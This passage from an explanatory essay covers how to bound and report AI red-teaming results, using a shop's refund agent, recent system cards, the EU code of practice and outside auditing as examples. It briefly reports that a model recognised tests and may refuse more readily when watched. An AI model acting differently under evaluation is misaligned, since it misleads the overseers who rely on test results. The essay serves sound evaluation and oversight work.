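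1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

So even if the testers fail 300 times, an attacker who is only a little more persistent could still be almost certain to succeed. To show that an attacker with 500 tries has at most a 5% chance of success, the testers would need about 29,000 independent attempts without a success.

Real attempts aren't independent, though. Suppose ten testers make 30 attempts each. After a first lie fails, a tester's next 29 attempts may be variations on it, and they will tend to fail for the same reason. Statisticians can allow for this by dividing the number of attempts by

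1 + (*m* − 1)*r*,

where *m* is the number of attempts per tester and *r* is the correlation between attempts by the same tester. If *r* is 0.2, the divisor is 6.8, so the 300 attempts are worth about 44 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 6.6%. A test without any successes can't reveal *r*, so the testers have to estimate it from earlier tests.

The 99% figure also assumes that attempts are independent, and it could be much too high. Suppose one attacker in 50 knows a trick that works half the time, and the other 49 can never succeed. The average success rate is still 1% per attempt, but an attacker picked at random has only about a 2% chance of succeeding in 500 tries. Among 100 attackers picked at random, however, there is an 87% chance that at least one knows the trick.

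An owner can avoid much of this trouble by counting whole campaigns. If 59 separate stand-ins each make 500 attempts and none succeeds, the 95% upper bound on a campaign's success rate is about 5%. That takes 29,500 attempts, nearly the same number as before, but the attempts within a campaign don't have to be independent, so the stand-ins can learn as they go. The campaigns must still be independent of each other, so 59 copies of the same AI attacker wouldn't do.

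Either bound covers only attackers like those in the test. If people typed all 300 attempts into a chat in English, the 1% figure does not apply to attackers who write in Hausa or telephone the staff.

### What the report should state

Suppose the shop has repaired its agent again, and four new pairs of testers have each spent a week attacking the result, version 6. They made 460 attempts and got no refunds. The shop's report might contain these entries:

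| What to state | The shop's entry |
|---|---|
| Attackers represented | Two refund scammers with ordinary programming skills, $500 a month and free evenings |
| Attackers left out | People who telephone staff, use stolen accounts or have help in the warehouse |
| Evidence for the likeness | A comparison with the shop's fraud records, which couldn't validate the testers' ingenuity |
| Budget and access | Four weeks of 115 attempts, through new accounts, with only the agent's replies as feedback |
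| Rules of engagement | A copy of the shop with play money; stop if the agent reaches real customer data |
| Success and result | A refund for goods that the tester kept; none in 460 attempts |
| Declared limitations | Severe: no telephone calls. Major: too few attempts to show that the scam would lose money |
| Direction of likely error | The agent probably looks too safe, because real scammers may be more inventive |
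| Expiry | 31 March 2027, or earlier if the agent, its underlying model, the refund rules or the scammers' methods change |

The test doesn't rule out a profitable attack. With no refunds in 460 independent attempts, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.65%, which is above the scammers' break-even rate of 0.5%. The shop would need about 600 attempts without a refund to get the bound below that rate, and more if each pair's attempts resemble one another. Readers can work this out only if the report gives the correct number of attempts along with "no successful attacks".

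The entry for limitations should rank them so that the serious ones don't get lost among the trivial. DOT&E asks military test planners to identify the critical, severe or major limitations that come from a poor portrayal of the threat, and to plan how to reduce them. If the stand-in's success rate varied with its budget, the report should include the full curve of success rate against budget. If two teams worked separately, the report should estimate how many flaws neither team found.

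An AI model may recognise that it is being tested, which is an unusual source of error that testers have to declare. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's November system card, quotes the company as reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. If a model refuses more readily when it suspects a test, the result will make it look safer than it is.

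### System cards from late 2026

OpenAI's September card for GPT-6 Astra contains much of what belongs in such a report. OpenAI describes the access it gave testers, including information about which safeguard had blocked an attack. Its internal testers could also read the model's reasoning and the safeguards' policies, which OpenAI says made weaknesses easier to find than they would be for outsiders. OpenAI also says that jailbreak tests on the model alone leave out the protections around it. For attackers who adapt over several messages, it reports results by number of attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

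OpenAI also discloses a weakness in its fixed jailbreak test. The company built the prompts to beat earlier models, so those models were bound to score worse than GPT-6 Astra. To check that the new model hadn't just learned to resist the attacks it was trained on, OpenAI took half the prompts from an AI attacker it hadn't used in training.

Some of the other figures are easy to misjudge. In OpenAI's tests of prompt injection through outside content, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. This is a large improvement, but if attempts were independent, an attacker who made 500 would still have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

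OpenAI also hired four private organisations to look for jailbreaks in the safeguarded system, and none found one that met its criteria. Its account of their work doesn't give the number of people, hours or attempts, so readers can't calculate an upper bound. Under its criteria, OpenAI first assesses how wide a range of forbidden requests a jailbreak unlocks, then how much ability the model loses. This is a sensible way to rank jailbreaks that many criminals might share, but a lone attacker may need only one answer, so a narrow jailbreak that scores badly for coverage could be enough.

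OpenAI estimates that part of its own automated testing took 200,000 hours on a standard processor, counting only the computing used by the model under attack. That figure is hard to interpret without an attacker's budget for comparison. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, it comes to $300,000, which is far more than the shop's scammers could afford but within the million dollars that RAND allows a major criminal group for one operation.

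The claims need an expiry date because models and their safeguards can change within months. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card. According to Mowshowitz, the company disclosed that jailbreak resistance had got worse in places, and it adjusted which high-risk requests its new models refuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections on threat modelling, including one on biological and chemical threats, where readers should expect to find the attackers described.

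Testers also have to state which safeguards their claim covers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model released in two forms. Fable has extra safeguards against high-risk requests in biology and cybersecurity, so a test of Fable alone would give little evidence of what a Mythos user could do. In its June card for the previous pair, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This claim specifies the safeguards but is vague about the attacker, since both a rich criminal gang and a state are well resourced.

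Anthropic's most important biological tests have also become harder for outsiders to check. The LessWrong commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* complains that Anthropic has drifted from formal tests towards "vibe checks" because models keep getting top marks on the formal ones. Anthropic now also uses red-teaming, trials with people and tabletop exercises. These can be closer to what a real attacker is trying to do than multiple-choice questions are, but they depend more on judgement. Readers therefore need to know who made the judgement, what evidence they saw and what would have changed their minds.

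### What the EU's code asks for

The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most advanced models. Developers who sign it send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model before release.

The code covers several entries in the shop's table. Testers must try to get at least as much out of the model as the relevant attackers could. The developer must name the kinds of attacker it intends to stop from stealing the model. The report to the AI Office explains why the developer considers the risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. Developers generally have to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, and sooner if something undermines the reasoning.

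The code doesn't require developers to compare the stand-in line by line with evidence about real attackers, or to state in which direction each difference is likely to skew the result. A developer could therefore comply and still leave the AI Office unsure whether a low success rate came from a strong defence or a weak attacker. The public sees less than the AI Office, because developers need to publish only a summary, with sensitive details removed, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

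Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a full description of a working jailbreak would help attackers. But a developer can publish the number of attempts, the testers' budget and the types of attacker the test left out without revealing how to carry out the jailbreak.

### Who approves the claim

A developer with a launch date has a reason to conclude that attackers will fail because its testers did. Someone other than the developer should decide whether the evidence is good enough, as with accrediting a stand-in. The code of practice requires outside evaluators for most of the models it covers, but makes exceptions, such as when a developer has searched for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any.

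Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want outside auditors to verify developers' claims using confidential information, including staff interviews and records of decisions. They propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to audit at either of the top two levels. For now, an approval can show that an outsider found the evidence adequate, but it can't rule out that the company withheld an embarrassing test.

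*FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, is more cautious. It recognises that outsiders can add expertise and independence, but describes their assessments as something to use "where appropriate". If the developer decides what is appropriate, it can leave out the tests it most expects to fail. Developers have an interest in this question, but so do some of Brundage's co-authors, whose employers evaluate AI models and would probably get more work if audits became standard.

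Developers usually object that outside approval is slow, expensive and risky for their secrets. The objection about speed has weakened. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. It found that an early version with the classifiers off refused only 2.1% of requests for help in evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, whereas earlier models had refused them all. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that also refused them all. The versions with full safeguards had blocked these requests throughout, so ordinary users would have been protected, but the early version would have refused few such requests from anyone who got past the classifiers.

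SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. It worked quickly partly because it already had its tests. A trial with human novices is too slow to repeat for every release, but the approver can narrow the claim instead. If nobody has tested whether novices can carry out the laboratory work, the developer may say that the safeguards blocked certain requests, but not that the model gives novices no useful help. If the narrower claim isn't enough to justify the release, it is worth delaying the release to run the missing test.

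Cost is a problem for small companies, but an internal reviewer is enough where little harm is likely, as with the shop's agent. For a model that might help someone cause mass deaths, the laboratory trial's $1.9 million cost seems modest. Some outside checks can also be shared. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a voluntary US government programme in which developers submit models for testing on data that they can't see during training. Hidden questions are harder to train for than public ones, but they are still a fixed list, so such a programme can't replace attackers who adapt.

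As for secrecy, companies already show confidential records to financial auditors and let penetration testers into their networks. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, then giving the board the full report and publishing a shortened version. Material could still leak, and giving more people access to jailbreaks and model internals does give spies more targets. That is a reason to limit what each auditor can take away, but it doesn't require the developer to approve its own claim.

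Paying the approver is also a problem because the developer can hire whoever is easiest to please. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and a body that audits the auditors. Until such safeguards exist, a developer could at least let the outside approver publish any disagreement. The approver should also be able to withdraw approval when a new model or new intelligence makes the claim out of date, because the developer will seldom do so quickly.
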